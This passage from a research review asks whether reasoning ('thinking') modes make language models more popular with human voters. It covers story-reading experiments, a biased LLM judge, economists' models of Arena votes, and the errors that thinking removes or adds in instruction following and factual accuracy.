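The student readers barely agreed with one another. Pairs of readers picked the same overall favourite 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, averaged 0.070 across the six questions. It was highest for empathy, at 0.186.

The researchers argue that this reflects differences in taste rather than carelessness. Readers spent a median of 5.2 minutes on each pair and kept a steady pace. Leaving out any one reader changed the thinking models' share of votes by at most 4.1 points. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely matched their answer on at least one quality. Some seemed to care most about engagement and authenticity, while others weighed all five qualities.

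Careless reading seems unlikely, but the evidence for distinct tastes is weaker. A reader who picked a favourite almost at random and then answered the other questions to match would also look consistent. 60 choices are also very few for estimating how much someone values each of five overlapping qualities.

The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers chose the same favourite, as a sign that readers can agree when one story is clearly better. If the readers had chosen at random, all seven would agree on a given pair one time in 64. Across 60 pairs, that would produce about one unanimous choice on average, and three or more about 7% of the time.

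The readers' individual totals are better evidence of taste. One reader preferred the thinking model's story in 48 of the 60 pairs, and another in only 22. A reader choosing at random would almost never reach 48, so at least one reader had a consistent preference.

Many of the other votes may come from careful readers who found two stories equally good but had to choose one. The September version was more cautious, listing taste, noise and the limits of the rating scheme as possible causes of the disagreement. No reader in this study saw a pair twice, but asking readers to judge some pairs again a few weeks later would help to separate these causes. Readers with firm tastes would mostly repeat their choices, while indifferent readers often would not.

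Low agreement also makes seven votes weak evidence about any one pair. The researchers measured the reliability of the average vote at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 57 readers per pair.

Results for humour were similar. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three people to judge 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on 31.7% of them. If they had chosen at random, they would have all agreed on about 25%. The study had only five pairs for each of its 12 comparisons, too few to show whether people found thinking or non-thinking models funnier.

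People sometimes agree more than this about open-ended writing. In *HEART*, human raters agreed with one another 79.5% of the time, but its models ranged from weak to strong, so many pairs had an obvious winner. Agreement on the stories was probably low largely because the two stories in each pair were close in quality.

### An LLM judge chose the thinking model 59 times out of 60

The researchers also built an LLM judge that scored each story from 1 to 5 on the same five qualities. They tested several setups of three models, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B, on older stories that people had already rated. For each quality, they used the setup that best matched the human ratings. The combined judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.644, where 1 is a perfect match. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose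 the setups and to test the result.

On the new stories, the judge gave the thinking model the higher average score in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. The judge scored GPT-5 higher in all 40 of its pairs and R1 higher in 19 of 20.

The contrast between 98.3% and 55.2% overstates the disagreement, because one figure counts pairs and the other counts individual votes. If thinking models wrote slightly better stories every time, a very precise judge would choose their story in every pair, but human votes would still split almost evenly.

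The DeepSeek stories suggest that the judge was biased, not just more precise. It agreed with the majority of readers on only 30% of the 20 pairs. It chose R1's story in 19 of them, so the majority can have chosen R1's in at most seven. In one pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, but the judge scored R1's higher.

### What might explain the judge's preference

The thinking models won between 87% and 99% of comparisons that were not ties under all five setups in the combined judge, so the bias did not come from one faulty setup. However, three of the five used Llama 3.1 70B, so they are not independent checks. The order of the stories can't have caused the bias either, because the judge scored each one separately.

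LLM judges often prefer longer text, but this judge tended to score longer stories lower. GPT-5's stories were also about 40 words shorter than GPT-4o's.

Another possible cause is familiarity, since a judge might favour text that resembles what it would write itself. The researchers tested this by measuring how predictable each story was to Llama 3.1 70B. In all 60 pairs, the thinking model's story was less predictable, which is the opposite of what this explanation requires. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt it, because training a pretrained model to be an assistant made the model's own stories more predictable but barely shifted its preferences as a judge towards predictable stories.

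Sentence length explains part of the bias. GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average, and the judge rated stories with shorter sentences as more engaging. Human readers also tended to prefer GPT-5 more when its sentences were shorter, so its lead with them may be partly due to style. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length, and the judge still favoured R1. The researchers suggest that polish or openly stated emotion might matter, but they had no reliable way to measure either.

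Results from other tasks suggest that LLM judges have no general preference for thinking. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the story judge, also ranked the joke-writing models that Ajayi and Mitra trained. It placed two thinking versions below their non-thinking counterparts, apparently because the thinking versions tended to explain the joke.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in 11 models, keeping the weights the same, and had an LLM judge score their replies in emotional support conversations on a ten-point scale. Thinking had no clear effect, changing the score by +0.17 (interval −0.17 to +0.57). They withdrew their earlier claim, based on comparing different models, that reasoning made such replies worse. The story judge was therefore more likely responding to the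 writing style of R1 and GPT-5 than to a general effect of thinking on writing.

### Replacing voters with a model

Many writing benchmarks use LLM judges because human votes are slow and expensive. If a judge scores the style of thinking models higher than people do, the benchmark will overstate how much readers gain from them. Alibaba's April hybrid may be an example, since turning thinking on raised its writing scores from LLM judges but lowered its rating from Arena's voters.

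The advantage on such benchmarks is often tiny. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of three models on two writing benchmarks. Thinking raised the score in all six comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 0.9 points out of 100, while it raised AIME scores by more than 40 points. Reporting only the winner would make thinking look like a reliable advantage in writing, even though the scores were almost equal. When reasoning about a piece of writing, the models mostly made plans and rarely checked or revised their work.

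Matching earlier human ratings well doesn't rule out this problem. The older stories included work by people and by much weaker models, so their quality varied widely. A judge can tell a poor story from a good one and still be unreliable when both are good. Agreement between judges does little to rule it out either, because all five setups in the story study favored the same side.

In *HEART*, LLM judges agreed with people on 78.7% of all pairs, almost as often as people agreed with one another, but on only 61.3% of pairs where people had no clear consensus. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which tested subjective writing preferences, general-purpose LLM judges picked the preferred text only 53.9% of the time. Judges that reasoned before deciding were not consistently better.

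Two versions of one model are often closely matched, so an LLM judge is least trustworthy when comparing thinking and instruct variants. A developer relying on the story judge would have chosen R1 over V3 for fiction with great confidence, though readers slightly preferred V3. Collecting human votes on a sample of the same pairs of stories would have revealed the conflict before the developer chose.

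## What a more accurate answer is worth in Arena votes

Thinking may make a model's answers more accurate, but this raises its rating only if voters reward the improvement. Two studies by economists use the same public votes to estimate what Arena voters value. Voters prefer accurate answers, but they reward correcting a bad answer far more than perfecting a good one. A modest difference in length can cancel a small gain in accuracy.

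### Grading 256,634 answers

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 English-language battles between 105 models from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025. Votes alone don't show which answers were accurate, so the researchers had a language model, GLM 5.2, grade every answer from 0 to 10.

A 10 meant every checkable claim was correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allowed for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 meant the answer was fundamentally wrong or made up. GLM was told to ignore style, length and helpfulness. For creative prompts with nothing to check, it graded whether the text was consistent and followed the user's instructions.

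To test these grades, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade a sample of about 2,800 answers. They sorted the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10), and estimated that the two judges put 81% of answers in the same group. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60. Opus kept 91% of GLM's high scores in the high group but only 46% of its middle scores in the middle group, and moved 37% of the middle scores up to high.

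Grading errors probably make accuracy look less valuable than it is. If GLM gives the more accurate answer a lower score, a voter who picks that answer appears not to care about accuracy.

### How the study models a vote

The researchers assume that each answer has a value V to the voter who reads it. In simplified form:

V = m + β·x − w·L(s)

- m is how much the voter likes the model's answers for reasons that the other terms don't capture.
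- x lists 13 features of the answer's style, such as length, bold text, tables and emoji, and β lists how much the voter likes each one.
- s is the accuracy score, and L(s) is the value an answer loses by scoring s instead of 10.
- w is the weight the voter puts on accuracy. It averages 1 across voters and can't be negative.

The full equation also has a small bonus for the answer on the right, and it lets the weights on style and accuracy change with the prompt. If the voter doesn't reject both answers, the chance of a vote for A is

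P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with extra terms, much like Arena's style control. V is in logits (natural logarithms of the odds), and a lead of one logit equals about 174 rating points.

The researchers estimated the ten steps on the accuracy scale separately rather than assuming that each matters equally. They required only that a lower score never count in an answer's favor.

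### What accuracy and length are worth

The table gives the main estimates for a voter with average tastes. Each row shows the estimated effect of changing one thing about an answer while keeping everything else the same.

| Change to one answer | Gain in logits | Win rate over the unchanged answer | Equivalent lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 8 to 9 | 0.11 | 52.7% | 19 |
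| Accuracy from 9 to 10 | 0.13 | 53.2% | 23 |
| Accuracy from 7 to 10 | 0.29 | 57% | 50 |
| Accuracy from 3 to 7 | 1.0 | 73% | about 175 |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% | 68 |
| Includes a table | 0.16 | 54% | 28 |

A perfect answer beats one with a noticeable flaw only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins slightly more often than that. The study measures length on a logarithmic scale, so one standard deviation multiplies the length by a fixed amount. This is probably roughly three, since the shortest tenth of answers had at most 81 tokens and the longest tenth at least 1,700.

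Suppose thinking raises an answer's accuracy from 8 to 9. L(8) is 0.24 and L(9) is 0.13, so the answer gains 0.11 logits and would win 52.7% of votes against the old version. If the new answer is also 0.28 standard deviations shorter, about the difference between 600 tokens and 430, it loses 0.28 × 0.39, or 0.11 logits, and the vote is even again.

A thinking model can also gain votes from length if it writes longer answers. Voters on Scale AI's Showdown also favoured longer answers, and Claude's thinking versions seem to have written more there. Arena's default ratings include style control, which should remove most of the effect of length, whether it helps or hurts the thinking model.

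Claude's thinking versions lead on Arena by an average of about 7 rating points, or 0.04 logits. Raising every answer from 8 to 9 would increase the rating by almost three times as much.

These estimates come mostly from comparisons of unrelated models, and accuracy may matter somewhat more when voters compare two versions of one model. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes were more decisive when two answers had similar wording, perhaps because voters had fewer other differences to weigh. If their multiplier of 1.37 for versions of one model applied here, a perfect answer would beat one scored 7 about 60% of the time instead of 57%.

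### Is length just padding?

A longer answer may also be more complete, and an accuracy score doesn't measure completeness. A one-word answer to "What is the cube root of 27?" can score 10 for accuracy. Some of the value that Fradkin and colleagues assign to length may therefore come from completeness.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from compar:IA and found that extra length helped short answers more than long ones. Overall, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3%, equivalent to a win rate of 52%. The increase was 44.6% among answers of below-median length and 6.3% among longer ones. We would expect this if voters want enough detail and care less about anything beyond that.

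Formatting is just as hard to separate from content. Bold text raised the odds by 27% when the researchers considered it alone, by 19% when they controlled for other formatting, and by 11% when they also controlled for length and language. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so each estimate depends on which other features the researchers controlled for.

The link with bold text also fell from 15.8% in conversations with one user message to 3.1% in longer ones. People who continue a conversation may read more closely, but they may also ask different questions, so this doesn't prove that close reading makes formatting matter less. An experiment that changed only the formatting of identical answers would show how much of the effect is due to style.

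### Correcting a bad answer pays more

An extra point of accuracy is worth much more when the starting score is low. Moving from 1 to 2 adds about 1.0 logits, from 3 to 4 about 0.5, and from 9 to 10 0.13. A likely reason is that voters notice when an answer is plainly wrong but often miss one unsupported claim in an otherwise correct answer.

Correcting one bad answer in 20 can gain a model almost as many votes as perfecting half of its answers. If thinking raises half of a model's answers from a score of 9 to 10, the thinking version wins 53.2% of votes on those prompts and 51.6% overall. If thinking instead raises one answer in 20 from 3 to 10 and changes nothing else, the thinking version wins 79% of votes on those prompts and 51.4% overall.

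Either improvement would add only 10 or 11 rating points. The second could look much larger on a hard benchmark, where a model has many more wrong answers to correct.

Bad answers were fairly rare in the Arena data. About 15% scored 3 or lower, and about 65% scored at least 8. The researchers also collected answers from ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and only 6% of those scored 3 or lower. Stronger models give fewer bad answers to ordinary prompts, so thinking has less to correct.

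This matters when applying the results to current models, because most models in the study are much weaker. The 73 of them that Epoch AI covers average 131 on its capability index, below even the 138 of Qwen's Instruct-2507 from July 2025. If newer models make fewer plain mistakes in chat, accuracy gains from thinking should now win fewer votes than these estimates suggest. But users may also send harder prompts as models improve, which would make accuracy gains win more votes.

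The Claude pairs on Arena fit this only loosely, since the gain from thinking doesn't shrink steadily from older models to newer ones.

### A benchmark score says little about one answer

Fradkin and colleagues compared the accuracy scores with an index from Artificial Analysis that combines seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Across models, the average accuracy score correlated with the index at 0.66, so models with better benchmark scores tended to give Arena's users more accurate answers.

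Yet only 9% of the variation in accuracy was between models' averages, and the other 91% was among answers from the same model. Among the 20 models with the most answers, the averages ran from 6.5 to 8.8, while the standard deviation across individual answers was 3.0. A model that averages 6.5 still gives many answers that score 10, and one that averages 8.8 gives some that score 3.

Some of that 91% comes from the difficulty of the prompt. In a battle, both models face the same prompt, so its difficulty can't explain which one wins. The researchers got closer to what matters in a battle by having nine models answer 497 prompts five times each. They then estimated the value of each answer to an average voter and split the variation into four parts:

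| Source of variation in an answer's value | Share |
|---|---|
| The prompt, which affects all models alike | 44% |
| Chance differences between repeated answers | 25% |
| How well a model suits that particular prompt | 24% |
| The model's average advantage | 7.4% |

Even after excluding variation due to the prompt, a model's average advantage accounts for only about 13% of the remaining variation in the value of answers. When the same model answered the same question again, the value of its answer varied with a standard deviation of 0.56 logits, almost twice the difference in value between an accuracy score of 7 and a perfect 10.

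Accuracy also can't decide the vote in many battles, because neither answer is more accurate. The two answers received the same score in nearly 40% of the battles where the voter didn't reject both. When the scores differed, the higher-scoring answer won 58% of the time.

### From benchmark points to votes

A model that scores ten points higher on the benchmark index wins about 53% of votes (an advantage of 0.12 logits) against a model whose answers have the same style and accuracy. In a simpler analysis that doesn't hold style or accuracy fixed, the same lead corresponds to a win rate of 56% (0.25 logits). About half of high-scoring models' advantage therefore seems to come from more accurate and better-presented answers.

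This figure is a poor guide to the effect of switching thinking on. Turning on thinking in Alibaba's April hybrid raised its AIME score by 57 points. AIME carries an eighth of the weight in the index, so that gain alone would add 7 points to the index, and gains on the other benchmarks could easily bring the total to 10. At 0.25 logits per ten index points, the thinking mode should lead by about 43 rating points on Arena. It was actually 27 points behind, and the Claude models gained only about 7 rating points on average.

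The relationship across models reflects much more than reasoning. Models with high benchmark scores are often newer, and Fradkin and colleagues note that they may also have had more training for conversation. Turning on thinking improves the benchmark scores without adding that training.

### Caoui's estimates for thinking models

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, had already fitted a similar model to the same two sets of votes. The main difference is that Caoui used each language model's benchmark scores as a proxy for the correctness of its answers, rather than grading the answers individually. The table compares the average effects in logits, with the standard deviation across voters in brackets.

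| | Fradkin and colleagues | Caoui |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more points on the benchmark index | 0.12 (0.02) | 0.34 (0.08) |
| Thinking model | −0.05 (0.63) | −0.37 (0.40) |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 (0.30) | 0.69 (1.10) |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 0.06 (0.26) | 0.10 (0.68) |
| Includes a table | 0.16 (0.78) | 0.21 (0.85) |
| Includes emoji | 0.10 (0.99) | 0.09 (1.18) |

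Caoui's larger benchmark effect is unsurprising, because it includes the value of more accurate answers. The length estimates aren't directly comparable, because Caoui appears to use the number of tokens rather than its logarithm.

The row for thinking models shows that, in Caoui's estimates, voters like them 0.37 logits less than other models with the same benchmark scores. A thinking model would need about 11 more index points than a non-thinking model to be equally popular. On these figures, a model that gained ten index points from thinking would almost tie with its non-thinking version, which is close to what Arena shows for most pairs.

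The estimate for thinking models may be negative because thinking raises scores in competition mathematics and coding by more than it improves answers to everyday prompts. The index would then overstate how good a thinking model is at ordinary chat, and the negative estimate would offset this. This explanation is simpler than Caoui's suggestion that voters dislike waiting for thinking models. The data contain no response times, and on compar:IA, delays caused by congestion had no detectable effect on votes.

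Fradkin and colleagues found no clear penalty. Their estimate is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.07. Caoui's standard error is 0.03, which is probably too small because it seems to account for random noise in the votes but not for unmeasured differences between models. Only about 24 of the 105 models in the newer study think before answering, so a few unusually popular or unpopular ones could change the result. Direct comparisons between two modes of the same model are still better evidence.

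The value of capability also depends on the task. Caoui found that higher scores on coding benchmarks went with greater appeal to users on mathematics and coding prompts, but with lower appeal on at least half of the prompts in writing, casual conversation and information seeking. Caoui also estimated how much better off users were with the models of July 2025 than with those of July 2024. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain overall, 71% in coding and 56% in practical guidance. The rest came from tone, formatting and other features of style.

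So intelligence still accounted for the larger part of a year's progress, even in everyday tasks. The changes over that year, including new models with new training data, were much larger than the change from turning on thinking.

### How much voters differ

Users can have strong, opposing preferences that don't show up in an average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table, even though the average user likes tables. They also estimate that 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers.

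Voters also vary widely in how much they favor thinking models, with a standard deviation of 0.63 logits around an average close to zero. A voter one standard deviation above the average would choose a thinking model over an otherwise identical rival about 65% of the time, and a voter one standard deviation below would choose it about 35% of the time. A near-tie in the ratings could therefore come from two groups of voters whose opposite preferences mostly cancel out. Caoui's estimate of the spread is too imprecise to confirm this explanation.

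Voters also differ in how much they reward accuracy. In the main estimates, 16% of voters give it no weight, while a voter at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, an estimate in which 10% of voters mildly prefer them fits the data equally well.

A third version sorts users into three groups and fits better than the other two. In it, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average weight. That last group accounts for roughly 90% of the total weight on accuracy. A thinking model could be clearly better for those users and still gain very little in the overall rating.

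These "users" may not be fixed types of people. The study treats each battle as if it came from a different person, so its results can't distinguish a voter who never cares about accuracy from one who was asking for a joke in that battle. Errors by the accuracy judge may also account for some of the apparent indifference.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an early set of Arena data. The correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model.

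The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that most people's preferences differ sharply from the overall ranking. The 20 models form 190 possible pairs, and a typical voter had judged only a few dozen. Personal rankings based on so few votes would look erratic even if everyone had the same tastes. The two methods also gave very different results from the same votes, which suggests that much of the disagreement is noise.

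The short-story experiment is better evidence of a lasting taste, because one of its readers consistently favoured the thinking models. Arena could check for such tastes by comparing how its regular voters judge thinking models in different months.

Arena's voters are also self-selected and differ from the general public. Caoui says they include many researchers, engineers and early adopters, who may notice small differences in quality that others miss. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of their English-language prompts, compared with 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations by 2025. A more accurate answer may win even fewer votes among ordinary users than on Arena.

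## Errors that thinking removes and errors it adds

Fradkin and colleagues' estimates suggest that a model wins far more votes by correcting a plainly wrong answer than by perfecting a good one. If so, the effect of thinking on votes depends on which errors it changes. An accuracy score reflects only the balance between errors removed and errors added, so it can't show which errors changed. In studies of matched models, thinking mostly removes mistakes in calculation and logic. It can also cause models to break instructions, invent facts and answer trivial questions wrongly, though how often varies a lot between model families.

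### Counting four outcomes

Researchers measure both kinds of change by giving the two versions of a model the same questions and counting how often both are right, only the thinking version is right, only the instruct version is right, and both are wrong. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) calls it a "deliberative success" when only the thinking mode is right and an "intuitive leap" when only the direct mode is. In its tests of two models, deliberative successes were more common than intuitive leaps.

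The table shows invented results for 200 questions.

| | Instruct right | Instruct wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking right | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Thinking wrong | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

Thinking raised accuracy from 67% to 75%, and a benchmark score would show only this net change. The thinking version corrected 30 of the instruct version's wrong answers, but it also got 14 questions wrong, about one in ten of those the instruct version had answered correctly.

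McNemar's test checks whether a split like 30 to 14 could be chance. It ignores the 156 questions on which the versions were both right or both wrong, because these can't show which version is better. If neither version had an advantage, each of the other 44 questions would be like a coin toss. With b for the questions that only the thinking version got right and c for those that only the instruct version did, the test statistic is

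(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 14)² / 44 = 5.8

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the gain is probably real.

If the thinking version had instead fixed 16 answers and spoiled none, the gain would still be 8 percentage points, but the statistic would be 16. Users would then have no reason except speed or cost to go back to the instruct version, whereas in the original example they would also have the 14 answers that the thinking version spoiled.

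Randomness can distort counts of the errors that thinking removes and adds, since even two runs of the same version disagree on some questions. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right in either mode, one run in each mode will give different results half the time, even though thinking has changed nothing. Counts from single runs therefore exaggerate both the fixes and the new errors, but the net gain is about right on average. Running the instruct version twice would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

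The other problem is that a model with thinking switched off may still reason in its visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with thinking off to an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's answers were 2.7 times as long and contained words typical of a model reconsidering its work, which the older model never used. Comparing a model with thinking on and off may therefore understate what reasoning contributes, particularly in mathematics.

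### Slips, lost steps and first guesses

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), published in the same month as o1-preview, measured how much ordinary models improved when told to reason step by step. Across 14 models and 20 datasets, the gains were large in mathematics and logic and much smaller elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gain almost disappeared unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out symbolic steps more reliably, which dedicated solver programs did even better.

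*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when comparing thinking and non-thinking modes of the same weights. Small Qwen3 models read a request and two answers, then chose the better answer. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly.

| Kind of request | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
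| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | +1.0 |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | +18.7 |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | +3.5 |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | +19.0 |

These totals limit how many new errors thinking can have caused. With thinking on, the model got only 3.9% of the reasoning items wrong, so thinking can't have introduced errors on more than 3.9% of them, and it must have corrected errors on at least 19%. On ordinary chat, the direct mode got fewer than 5% of items wrong, so thinking had few errors to correct.

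The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers. On reasoning items, the 4B model gave the same verdict in both orders 76% of the time without thinking and 96% with it. A verdict that changes with the order can't rest on the content of the answers, so this is fairly direct evidence that thinking removes unchecked first guesses. On ordinary chat, the model was consistent 95% of the time in both modes. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below chance on hard chat even with thinking on, so thinking can't make up for a very weak model.

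Thinking can also catch factual errors. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models had to find false statements in text. With thinking on, they checked names, dates, institutions and places, which helped them find errors they missed without it and avoid false alarms. They also answered "uncertain" less often, which is useful unless the extra verdicts are wrong and mislead users.

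Some errors occur in both modes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models trust a source less when its statistics are impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B all treated impossible statistics almost exactly like valid ones, with thinking on or off. These errors belong in the "both wrong" group, so they don't give either version an advantage in votes.

### Similar totals, different errors

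More recent Claude models show that a stable total can hide changes in its parts. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) described small simulated worlds with rooms, doors, fires and floods to models. It then asked questions with known answers, some about what was currently visible and others about what would happen after an action.

| Error rate | Opus 4.6, thinking off | Opus 4.6, thinking on | Sonnet 4.6, thinking off | Sonnet 4.6, thinking on |
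|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5.9% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Reading what is visible | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Predicting what happens next | 20.1% | 25.2% | 19.7% | 24.0% |

Thinking cut misreadings of visible facts by more than half but raised the error rate for predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points. The increase is surprising because step-by-step reasoning seems suited to predicting the consequences of an action.

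Some of the harder prediction levels included notices that contradicted what the model had observed. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to believe these notices. Longer reasoning may give a model more opportunity to do so, though this is only a guess. It would fit what other researchers found when they added irrelevant details to easy questions.

### Ignored instructions

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes models worse at following instructions, using two benchmarks: IFEval, which has 541 prompts, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 more complicated ones. Asking 14 ordinary models to reason step by step lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of them. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

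Models trained to think lost much less. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench. DeepSeek's R1 scored 1.9 points lower than V3 on IFEval and the same on ComplexBench. The larger drops seen without such training are therefore weak evidence about current thinking variants, which are trained to move from reasoning to an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was rated 15 points higher on Arena with thinking on, so its small loss in instruction following did not decide how people voted.

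Li and colleagues read through the changed answers and found that reasoning helped with rules such as producing valid JSON, a structured data format, or using a rare letter a set number of times. Reasoning hurt when the model focused on content and overlooked a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one. For example, a model might add an English explanation to an answer the user wanted only in another language.

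*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a cleaner test on IFEval, which ran five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models with thinking on and off. For some of these models, the table shows the share of prompts whose result changed.

| Model | Fixed by thinking | Spoiled by thinking | Net change in prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 11.8% | −3.5 |
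| Qwen3-14B | 4.8% | 5.4% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% | 6.8% | −2.2 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 12.6% | 9.1% | +3.3 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 11.8% | 11.6% | 0.0 |

Thinking lowered the scores of all five Qwen3 models, raised those of three Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged. The McNemar statistic is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, for all nine models. For Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest drop, thinking fixed the responses to about 45 prompts and spoiled those to 64, giving a statistic of 3.3. No single model shows a clear net effect, but the drops in all five Qwen3 models suggest a small real effect for that family. A small effect also fits the 0.9-point IFEval gap between Alibaba's two July models.

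The type of rule mattered more. Thinking raised Qwen3's scores by 5.3 percentage points on rules that call for planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of an answer, and lowered them by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, where one stray word or punctuation mark means failure. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the sorting itself accounts for part of that split. But with the same grouping, thinking also raised the scores of all four Hunyuan models by 11 to 20 points on planning rules and lowered them by 5 to 10 points on exact-form rules.

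Length explains much of the loss on exact form. Thinking barely changed the typical length of Qwen3's answers, but it made a few of them much longer, and a longer answer has more chances to break a rule such as a ban on commas. When the answers in both modes were of similar length, the loss was only about 2 points. This comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed the answer's length most, so 2 points may be an underestimate.

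Two results suggest that the rule-breaking starts when the model turns its reasoning into an answer. Senthil Kumar found that the reasoning often discussed the relevant rule even when the answer broke it. Li and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a prompt influences the next token, and found that models attended less to the rules when writing an answer after reasoning. *Thinking in a Crowd* describes a related failure in which the reasoning reaches the right conclusion but the final answer is wrong.

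*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reasoning models follow instructions attached to mathematics problems. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 problems, each with one to three added rules, such as answering in lowercase or ending with a set phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule in only 50.7% of its answers. Adding the rules also lowered its mathematical accuracy from 71.4% to 64.3%.

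Fu and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability and instruction following trade off against each other. Their best evidence is that limiting the length of the reasoning improved instruction following but reduced accuracy, and that models trained to reason did worse on general instruction tests than instruct models built from the same base. But the comparison across models is evidence against a trade-off. The larger Qwen3 models were among the best at both mathematics and following instructions, while several models that were weak at mathematics also failed to follow most of the instructions. A developer can evidently improve both abilities, even if lengthening one model's reasoning makes it somewhat worse at following instructions.

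### Invented facts

Worries that thinking models make things up grew after OpenAI (2025) published its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The card reported that both models hallucinated much more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| PersonQA | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. But when the models answered, o3 was wrong 36% of the time and o1 25%. The additional questions that o3 answered may have been harder, which would explain some of this difference. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result partly to its size, since smaller models know less.

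All three models think before answering, so the table can't show whether thinking causes hallucination. OpenAI's next generation of models gave a better comparison, and the result was the opposite. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, compares answers to the kind of prompts that ChatGPT users send.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
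|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, direct | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

In OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the thinking model made less than half as many incorrect claims as the direct model. It also made more correct claims, so the drop in errors didn't come simply from more cautious answers. The card presents the two as successors to o3 and GPT-4o, and they are best treated as related but separate models. Differences in training may account for some of the gap. Web access may also contribute, because reasoning is more useful when a model can look things up.

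The thinking model gave about 7 fewer seriously wrong answers in every 100, which should win it more votes. If avoiding a serious error raised each of those answers' accuracy scores from 3 to 10, Fradkin and colleagues' estimates imply a lead of about 14 rating points. That is probably too high, since one major error doesn't always lower an answer's score that much.

Comparisons of the same model with and without thinking give mixed results when it answers from memory. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on SimpleQA and on FRAMES, where each question requires several facts. Thinking cut GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate by over 30% on both tests, although its baseline was minimal reasoning rather than none. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 hallucinated less on FRAMES but not on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated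 more, partly because it had declined to answer over 58% of the questions without thinking. Declining that often keeps hallucinations low, but many users would find such a model useless.

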